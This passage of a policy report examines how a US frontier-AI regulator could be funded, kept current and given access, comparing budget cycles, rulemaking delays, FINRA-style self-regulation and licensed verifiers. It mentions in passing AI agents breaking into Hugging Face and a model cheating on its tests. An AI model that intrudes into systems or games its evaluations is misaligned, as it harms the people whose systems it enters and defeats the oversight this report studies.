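Even with a legal right, the investigators would have had to notice that transcripts were missing, and six days would have been too few for such a small team however complete the records were. The right would also achieve little if the regulator could not act on what it found. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because the bank cannot stop paying its supervisor, everyone knows how a concern will escalate, and the supervisor can ultimately order the bank to stop. They found none of these features in Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators.

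Voluntary access has advantages. OpenAI signed its four agreements about two months after making its pledge, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. Employees may also speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can fine their employer. So it makes sense to use voluntary evaluations while lawmakers prepare a statute, as long as nobody assumes that a company that agrees to them is legally required to allow them.

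An American statute would have to respect constitutional limits on searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, although they can get one without evidence of a specific violation. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. An AI regulator would probably need a warrant procedure and lawyers to run it. If lawmakers instead made access a condition of a licence, a company would have more to lose by refusing.

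### Trade secrets and classified information

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes care to protect. Classified information is information that government officials have restricted because its release could damage national security. It normally has to belong to the government or be under its control, so a developer's method of training a model is usually only a trade secret, while an intelligence agency's findings on how well the model can hack foreign networks might be classified. A single test report could contain both kinds of information.

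Trade secrecy mainly weakens the public's ability to check a regulator. Federal officials commit a crime if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and agencies can withhold those secrets from public records requests. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then discloses them. But these rules do not stop a congressional committee from demanding the information, so the legislators who set the regulator's budget can usually see it if they insist.

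Deciding what counts as a trade secret is harder. A person who had dealt with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method might explain why a model cheats on its tests. If the company can remove every mention of that method from the regulator's report, readers cannot tell whether the regulator found the cause. Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and have discussed watching evaluators at work or barring them from working at two companies at once. A public regulator could not accept such a ban, because it has to compare developers.

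Classification weakens oversight by the legislature as well as by the public. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but the staff who handle most of the detailed budget work do. An agency may also share its most sensitive findings only with the intelligence committees, even though other committees set its budget. Under Trump's June order, the government's tests of frontier models are classified, so the legislators who vote on the testers' budgets may never see the results. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see the information have little chance of enforcing that rule.

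### Judging a regulator whose findings are secret

Suppose a regulator spends $15 million and tells the public only that it completed 40 evaluations and found no serious problems. The models may be safe, or the tests may be poor. Lawmakers cannot decide whether to raise or cut the budget until they know which is true.

Closed briefings let officials show legislators confidential evidence quickly, which is useful in an emergency. But the agency chooses what to present, and legislators often cannot discuss it with independent experts. To ask good questions, a committee needs at least a few technical staff of its own with security clearances.

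An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, can read its files instead of relying on a briefing, as the NRC's inspector general did after the near miss at Davis-Besse. But such reviews usually come after the damage. Inspectors general also lack protection from the president. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. Auditors from GAO, which works for Congress, would be a useful second check on an AI regulator.

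Delayed publication gives the public the actual evidence once it has become less sensitive. The Federal Reserve names the banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility about two years later, so that people can judge its decisions without the disclosure causing a run on a struggling bank. Much of the secret information about an AI model may lose its value sooner, though instructions for building a weapon might have to stay secret indefinitely. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for a time limit on the redaction process. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stated reason and time period for anything withheld, and would let officials classify a record's contents but never its existence.

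A regulator can immediately publish aggregate reports on how many models it tested, how often developers refused access, the average time taken to fix a fault, and the cost of an evaluation. With only five to ten developers, some totals would point to a particular company, so the regulator might have to combine several years of data. The choice of figures also affects how the regulator behaves. If its budget depended on the number of evaluations, it could run many quick ones and miss problems that take months to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more revealing to count how many of a developer's decisions changed after someone challenged them. A regulator could publish that figure without revealing how any model works, and an inspector general could check it against the files.

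## Keeping powers and budget up to date with fast-moving technology

A regulator's budget and rules can both fall behind events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the administration had already sent Congress its fiscal 2027 budget request for CAISI. The deadline for agencies to submit their figures to the White House budget office (OMB) had passed ten months before the break-in. Rules can fall behind because writing one often takes longer than building a new generation of models.

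### From a budget request to the money

American agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). The table traces the fiscal 2027 budget, with the official deadlines from OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Agencies and OMB start planning |
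| 8 September 2025 | Agencies' requests are due at OMB |
| About the end of November 2025 | OMB tells agencies how much it has approved |
| 2 February 2026 | The president's budget is due in Congress (CAISI's request arrived in April) |
| 1 October 2026 | The fiscal year begins, on stopgap funding |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap funding runs out |

Congress is often late too. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) records that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, got its fiscal 2026 money through a law signed on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. That was about 21 months after planning began. For fiscal 2027, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills by late November and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27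 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that writes the Senate's spending bills, expected another stopgap until February or March. The full-year money would then arrive almost two years after planning began.

A stopgap law normally holds spending at last year's level and bans new activities. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes a draft of the current stopgap, lists this ban among the standard terms. If Congress created an AI regulator while such a law was in force, the regulator could have duties from its first day but no money to start on them. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap. The White House has asked for some in the next one, including money for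 missile defence and fighting wildfires. The president can also request extra money after an emergency, but Congress has to pass another law to provide it.

### From a draft rule to its effect

Before an agency publishes a significant draft rule, it sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that weighs costs and benefits. The agency revises the rule after public comment and sends it to OIRA again. OIRA has 90 days for each review, which can be extended. Reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011, according to ACUS (2014), a federal agency that studies government procedure. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, puts a typical review at about two and a half months. A rule with large economic effects must then wait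 another 60 days before it takes effect, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Estimates of the total time vary widely. In 2009 GAO reported that 16 rules it had studied took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies, not across the government. It found that the workplace safety agency took a decade on average to complete its four rules. A few very slow rules can raise an average a great deal without affecting the median.

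In a letter about GAO's study, Towns (2009), a member of Congress, pointed out that the SEC was the fastest agency, at about one year per rule. The SEC was also the only independent agency in the study and did not have to send its rules to OIRA for review. Its speed may have had other causes, but an AI regulator could no longer count on this exemption, because OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires independent agencies to submit their rules too.

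In an emergency, an agency can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* counted 128 economically major rules that agencies issued by this or a similar shortcut between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 concerned COVID-19, leaving about six a year on other subjects. The Commerce Department used a milder shortcut in October 2023, when it skipped the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China.

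Congress can also set a deadline. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Jay Obernolte, would give a new Commerce Department office 180 days to issue three sets of rules, with public comment on each. Two OIRA reviews at the old average of 50 days and a 60-day comment period would take 160 days, leaving the office 20 days to write the drafts, read the comments and finish the rules. If each review took two and a half months, the reviews and comment period alone would take about 210 days. Congress could make the deadline realistic by exempting the first rules from OIRA review, but this would remove a check on their quality.

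### What a 23-fold rise means for a regulator's workload

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by UK AISI, which used an 80% success rate, and by Anthropic were slower, at about four months. Over an 18-month budget cycle, a four-month doubling time gives

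2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

so a model at the end of the cycle could complete tasks about 23 times as long as a model at the start. With METR's 89 days, the figure is about 70. The Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, has risen much more evenly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That would be 21 points in 18 months, on a scale where GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scored 167.

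None of these figures translates directly into staff numbers. A regulator's testing workload depends on how many models it examines, how many kinds of danger it tests for, and how many hours each test takes. If it examines 30 models a year for four dangers and spends 200 staff hours testing each model for each danger, it needs 24,000 hours, or the direct work of about 16 people at the NRC's average of 1,481 hours a year. If longer tasks double the time per test and the regulator adds a fifth danger, the total rises to 60,000 hours, or about 41 people. That is a 2.5-fold increase in workload, compared with a 23-fold increase in task length.

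Even so, a regulator whose budget was fixed 18 months earlier would have fewer than half the people it needed. It would also have to replace its tests as models became too capable for them. METR says its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its newest measurements have already reached that point. AI tools could save some staff time.

### Mandates that can change without a new law

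Lawmakers can make a mandate last longer by stating a goal and leaving the details to the regulator. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as a duty to keep models safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly, and companies may comply with them without reducing the danger. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce, because the regulator's staff have to judge whether each company's methods are good enough.

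Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, overseeing companies closely, building up the regulator's expertise urgently and adding more rules later. Their advice assumes that a regulator can assess a company's practices even if it could not have designed those practices itself. A poorly funded regulator might be unable to do either, in which case a short list of rules it can check may protect the public better than a broad principle.

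*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines the two. The statute would name five areas of danger, including cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The regulator could add areas but not remove any, and it would update the detailed safety standards on a fixed cycle without reducing the public's margin of safety. If a danger arose between updates, senior officials could halt a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

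The numerical thresholds that determine which companies a law covers also need updating. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on the law-ai.org website, reports that the controls were ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

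Training compute could also fail as a measure in the opposite direction, because developers who find more efficient methods can build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider these efficiency gains when they set its thresholds, but allows them only to raise the thresholds. If a company used better methods to match the ability of a 10²⁶-operation model with a tenth of the compute, officials might conclude that the new model was just as dangerous, but they could not cover it until Congress passed another law.

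The restriction sensibly stops an agency from extending its authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. Lowering the compute threshold alone would bring in few small developers, since most of the bill's duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. But officials cannot lower those figures either. Even a justified increase could take years, because officials need to review the thresholds only every two years and a change cannot take effect until 180 days after they publish it.

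The EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on seven criteria that include the model's size, test results and number of users. Designation works well for a surprising new model, but the Commission needs staff who can notice the model and defend the decision. It also leaves companies less certain whether the stricter duties will apply to them.

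Lawmakers can instead write a definition that updates itself. An early version of a California bill, SB 1047, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if its developer used less compute. The definition would have kept pace with more efficient training, but someone would have had to decide what counted as equal performance. The final version dropped the test, and the governor vetoed the bill. ARI would start with a compute-based definition and have the regulator switch to one based on capabilities once it had a workable version.

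### Why *Loper Bright* requires flexibility to be explicit

For about forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous, accepted the department's definition as reasonable and upheld the rule. Today a court would choose the reading it thought fit the statute better, so the department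 could lose even with a reasonable definition.

"Frontier model" is at least as open to dispute as "small electric motor". If an AI statute told a regulator only to supervise "frontier models", a developer could challenge each new threshold the regulator set. The ruling still allows Congress to expressly delegate the definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore argues that Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which warned that courts would now play a commanding role in AI policy, probably overstates the ruling's effect.

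The wording of the delegation still matters. A power to update "the compute threshold" might not let a regulator switch to test results if a dangerous new kind of model needed little compute. A power to define frontier models by whatever criteria the regulator liked would be more flexible, but could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. A safer statute would expressly let the regulator define "frontier model", list compute, capability and risk as permitted criteria, and say that the regulator may widen or narrow the definition.

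Some agencies will regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued, and others will need more lawyers. Both are reasons to define the scope of the regulator's discretion in the statute, which adds no enforcement costs.

### Budgets that can grow between votes

Multi-year funding is the simplest way to free a regulator from the annual budget cycle, because it lets the regulator hire people without depending on next year's budget. But a later Congress can take the money back. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, received a large multi-year sum in 2022, and Republicans have since secured several significant cuts to it, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). The current stopgap funding measure protects the remaining money from another cut only until the measure expires.

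A reserve is better suited to a sudden need. A regulator with $15 million set aside could pay for a modest testing team for a year while Congress considered a larger budget. It would need advance permission to spend the money, as the SEC has for its reserve fund. A reserve cannot pay for a permanently larger workload, because the regulator would have to dismiss the team when the money ran out.

An automatic formula can handle lasting growth if it is tied to something that increases the regulator's workload. Suppose a regulator receives $20 million a year for fixed costs plus $6 million for each developer it covers. Its budget is $50 million with five developers and $80 million with ten. Tying the budget to task length would be absurd, since a 23-fold rise in task length would turn $50 million into $1.15 billion. A formula based on developers' revenue would raise money easily, but revenue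 can double without giving the regulator any more models to examine.

A supplementary assessment is an extra mid-year charge. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, imposed one after two large banks failed in 2023, to recover about $16 billion from the industry. That money refilled an insurance fund rather than paying for supervisors, but an AI statute could use the same method to fund an urgent investigation. Developers would reasonably want a limit on the size of the charge and a list of permitted reasons for it.

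Lawmakers could also release money when certain events occur, such as a serious incident or a model crossing a danger threshold in tests. For example, a reported loss of control might automatically give the regulator $5 million for an investigation. All developers should share the charge, so that a company does not pay extra for reporting an incident. The regulator would gain money by declaring an incident, which is a reason to have an outside official confirm it. A regulator that received money only after incidents would be badly placed to prevent them, so this funding works best as a supplement to a steady budget.

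### When only one side adapts

In the example of a regulator with $20 million in fixed costs, either the number of developers it covers or its budget might double without the other changing.

| | Developers covered | Budget | Left for each developer after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 5 | $50 million | $6 million |
| **Only coverage grows** | 10 | $50 million | $3 million |
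| **Only the budget grows** | 5 | $80 million | $12 million |
| **Both grow** | 10 | $80 million | $6 million |

Coverage can grow without anyone deciding to widen it, because more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper. ARI expects more developers, more areas of danger and more points at which a model needs examining, and thinks the volume of work, rather than a lack of expertise, will eventually overwhelm government examiners. An understaffed office with the powers in the FRONTIER Act could easily reduce its workload by raising the threshold until its staff could handle the number of companies covered. The bill tells officials to base the threshold on catastrophic risk, but a shortage of examiners could still influence them. Publishing the caseload alongside each change to the threshold would make that influence easier to spot.

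If a regulator's budget grows but its powers do not, it will have more money than it can use well. Suppose its statute covers only models that developers have released. It could double the hours it spends on each of them, but it could not examine an internal model, even if its staff were worried about it. Companies could then fairly complain that they were paying more for oversight that missed the main danger. Lawmakers might respond by cutting the charge when they should have widened the mandate.

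### Democratic control of automatic growth

The main objection to automatic funding is that it lets a regulator grow without elected representatives' approval. Congress could stop that growth only by passing a new law, which the president could veto, as with the CFPB's funding. A regulator that decided which companies it covers, and controlled a funding formula tied to that coverage, could also enlarge its budget by declaring more companies to be frontier developers.

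A cap on annual increases would address much of this objection. If the budget in the example could rise by no more than 25% a year, it would go from $50 million to $62.5 million in the first year after coverage doubled, to about $78 million in the second, and to the full $80 million in the third. A reserve could cover the $17.5 million gap in the first year. Lawmakers could also set an absolute ceiling, perhaps $100 million, and require a vote to exceed it. But the cap would have to be loose enough to allow for rapid change, or the regulator would again depend on the annual budget cycle.

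Scheduled reviews give legislators a regular chance to change the formula, and a sunset clause forces them to revisit it. Under ARI's blueprint, the whole system would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of particular functions would be spread over the later years, and GAO would examine each function before the deadline. This would give Congress evidence for its decision, but the reviews come late, so the regulator would still need to update its standards and thresholds much earlier.

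A sunset also gives opponents of regulation an advantage, because they only have to prevent a vote. The CFTC has kept working without a current authorization because its powers remain in law, but an AI regulator whose powers had expired could not. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping the basic safety duties permanent and letting only the funding formula and the power to change thresholds expire. They would then need a fallback budget, such as the previous year's amount, so the regulator could still enforce those duties if Congress missed the deadline.

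## Private inspectors and industry-funded regulators

Lawmakers who doubt that a public regulator can hire and adapt quickly enough can move part of its work, and most of the cost, to private bodies. They could create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) to do much of the regulator's job. The industry pays for the SRO, which writes and enforces binding rules for the industry under a government agency's supervision. Or they could hand over only the inspections by licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), which judge whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

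### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees about 3,200 American securities brokers. Its authority goes back to a 1938 law that let brokers form a national association under the SEC's supervision. Federal law now requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only one, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business.

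Compulsory membership also makes FINRA's fees hard for firms to refuse. FINRA charges each firm based on its revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume. These and other fees bring in more than $1 billion a year. FINRA's board approves the budget without a vote by Congress or the SEC, but FINRA must file any fee changes with the SEC, which can suspend them. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, but under its financial principles, it may not count on them when setting its budget or staff pay.

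Thomas reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. It can also inspect and penalise FINRA. Firms that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

None of this guarantees good supervision. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had warned the organization years earlier about the certificates of deposit that the financier Allen Stanford used to defraud investors of billions of dollars. Staff had doubted whether the certificates fell within their remit, much as the FCA's staff did with London Capital & Finance.

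### Who approves the budgets of NERC and the PCAOB

Two other private American regulators need a public agency's approval for their budgets. One is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the power grid. Congress made such rules compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout that hit about 50 million people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's budget each year, and electricity suppliers then pay in proportion to the power their customers use.

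The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to propose a rule and can send back a bad one, but cannot write its own. Setting a deadline can help FERC get the rule it wants. After gunfire damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days in March 2014 to propose a standard for protecting such sites. NERC submitted one in May, and FERC approved it in November.

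The PCAOB is not strictly an SRO, because the auditors it oversees do not govern it. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the companies whose accounts the auditors check, so an auditor cannot threaten its income by withholding a fee. The SEC can do the PCAOB far more damage than an auditor can, and in 2021 it dismissed the board's chairman.

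| | FINRA | NERC | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversees** | Securities brokers | Owners and operators of the power grid | Auditors of public companies and brokers |
| **Main payers** | Member firms | Electricity suppliers, which pass the cost on to customers | Public companies and brokers |
| **Who approves the budget** | Its own board | FERC | SEC |
| **Who chooses the board** | Members elect most industry governors; the board appoints the rest | Representatives of the industry and its customers elect independent trustees | SEC |
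| **Public control of rules** | SEC approves them and can rewrite them | FERC approves them or sends them back | SEC approves them and can amend them |

### Thomas's design and the levy on computing power

Thomas proposed an SRO for frontier AI in April 2026 and set out the details in July. Every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to obey its rules. A public supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would update that threshold, because established developers might otherwise set it to suit themselves. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule. It could ask the SRO for a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

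Member companies would elect some of the board's governors, but independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. An independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent governors. Thomas expects this rule to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the companies block their sharpest critics.

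The SRO's staff would examine a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before a developer used them, even internally. The SRO would impose lighter penalties such as extra testing and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

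The SRO would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and collect the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a lowest and a highest rate, as percentages of spending on computing. If a and b are those rates and C is yearly spending, the levy has to raise a sum between

a × C and b × C

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year and the statute sets a minimum rate of 0.02% and a maximum of 0.1%. The SRO must then raise between $40 million and $200 million. A budget of $120 million would need a rate of 0.06%. The lower limit stops a hostile supervisor from underfunding the SRO, and the upper limit stops the SRO from raising more without a new law. But both limits move with spending, so if spending doubled, the SRO would have to collect at least $80 million, even if it had no more developers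 to examine.

The levy partly reduces the regulator's dependence on two or three developers, and it makes foreign companies pay when they run models on American servers. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the world's cloud computing, and Google also develops frontier models. Some developers run their own data centres, so the statute would have to put a price on computing power that a company supplies to itself. Unless Congress limited the levy to AI work, a hospital that rented servers for its patient records would also help pay for AI safety.

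### The other 2026 proposals

In June, Google published a plan for FARO, a body with FINRA's structure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own essay in July. Days later, Eastland and Cook, citing unnamed sources in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, described a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The table combines their account with Thomas's. "No detail" means neither account describes the point.

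| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | Sellers of computing power, under a compulsory levy | No detail beyond FINRA's structure | AI industry | Undecided in July |
| **Budget approval** | Public supervisor | No detail | No detail | No detail |
| **Pay** | About $1 million a year for good engineers | No detail | Industry money to attract talent | No detail |
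| **Board** | Majority of independent governors, plus elected industry governors | No detail | Independent technical experts | No detail; AI and Wall Street firms would help set standards |
| **Enforcement** | SRO examines and imposes lighter penalties; supervisor handles serious cases | Rules would cover foreign models; no detail on who checks | Experts review models; no detail on penalties | Would report to the SEC, whose role was unclear |

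The SEC has long experience with FINRA, but it would be an odd supervisor because, as Thomas points out, it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to test a model for biological or cyber dangers.

### What became of the Treasury plan

In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the Treasury plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August progress on the draft had reportedly stopped (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*).

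Opposition from other technology companies seems to have been decisive. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. The plan was almost certainly the Treasury's, though the newspaper's sources did not identify it. Musk had praised Hassabis's similar idea in July. Bessent himself told a House committee in September that large AI labs must not be allowed to capture their regulator, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

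On 29 September the administration settled for a voluntary accord with six companies instead, though the Treasury plan could still return. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a new federal task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

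Even if the order had been signed, it could not have created a body like FINRA, because only Congress can make companies join one and pay a general levy. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the agreed standards. A developer that could do without federal contracts could still leave the agreement and stop contributing money.

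### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill in the House of Representatives, would leave rule-writing to the government and inspections to independent verification organizations (IVOs). It covers "very large" developers, those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Each would have to hire an IVO to judge its safety plan, management and safeguards, including those for models it uses only internally.

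An IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In this last case, the IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had found the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

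The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to report any significant limit on its work. This access is much stronger than what OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators, because a developer that refused it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

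The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the proposed corrections were enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report again within seven days. It would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

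Section 5 does not itself require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. A developer that answered every report on time but rejected the advice could avoid a penalty under the section, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. The IVO would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This should make IVOs easier to recruit, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

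### Who picks and pays the verifier

The bill says only that the developer "shall retain" an IVO, which implies that the developer chooses and pays it. Another section forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but that ban applies to separate yearly audits of whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could extend the ban to them.

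Such a ban would not stop a developer from looking for a lenient IVO. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could take them to another. The temptation to be lenient could be stronger in AI because there are few customers. If five developers each hired a different IVO, each IVO would have one client and could lose all its verification income by displeasing it.

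Under Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund, a separate administrator would choose and pay the IVO. IVOs would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would first check their expertise and security, then compare prices only among those that qualified. A developer could object if an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would receive payment in stages as it completed the agreed work, and could not sell advice to the developer it evaluated.

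The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

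The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for smoke than for an AI model's dangers. Assignment would not enlarge the pool of evaluators either. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the few qualified people have close social and professional ties to the developers' staff and often share the staff's ideas about which risks matter.

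### The laws in California and Illinois

California and Illinois have each enacted a different half of such a system. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It sets a 2028 deadline for recognition but does not require any developer to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

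Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to license them, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

California could therefore end up with recognised IVOs that have no customers. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, but the state may only find out that an auditor was too lenient after something goes wrong. An Illinois developer could choose an IVO that California had recognised, which would give the public at least some evidence of the auditor's competence.

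### Which model is easier to capture

A developer cannot choose a more lenient SRO, because membership is compulsory and there is only one. But developers can weaken its rules, because they would sit on its board, help select the independent governors and lend staff to the committees that draft rules. Thomas argues that rivals will watch one another, because some company will always gain from strict enforcement of a particular rule. That is plausible when a rule burdens one developer more than another, but much less so when it burdens them all about equally.

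IVOs would not write the rules, so an industry that wanted weaker ones would have less to gain from influencing them. The danger is that IVOs could make a series of lenient judgements, each of which looks reasonable alone. Evidence from banks that choose their supervisor favours a single SRO or assigned IVOs over a market in which each developer picks its own IVO.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

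Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow private bodies to help the government regulate but not to regulate on their own authority. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

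In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing under the FTC. An appeals court found in 2022 that the FTC had too little control because it could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the rules but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts sided with the authority on both. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their cases in light of its ruling on the FCC's telephone fund.

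FINRA has faced a challenge under the same doctrine. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Thomas's design satisfies much of this case law, since the supervisor would approve every rule and could replace an inadequate one. But he would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit the SRO's rules, to protect the SRO from political interference. Tighter limits would leave the government with less of the control that the doctrine requires.

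His safety tests raise a harder problem, because an SRO that failed a model would keep it off the market, and the model might be obsolete after a few months of appeals. A court could see this refusal as similar to expelling a broker before the SEC's review. It would be safest for the supervisor to review such a refusal within days, and it would need its own engineers to do so.

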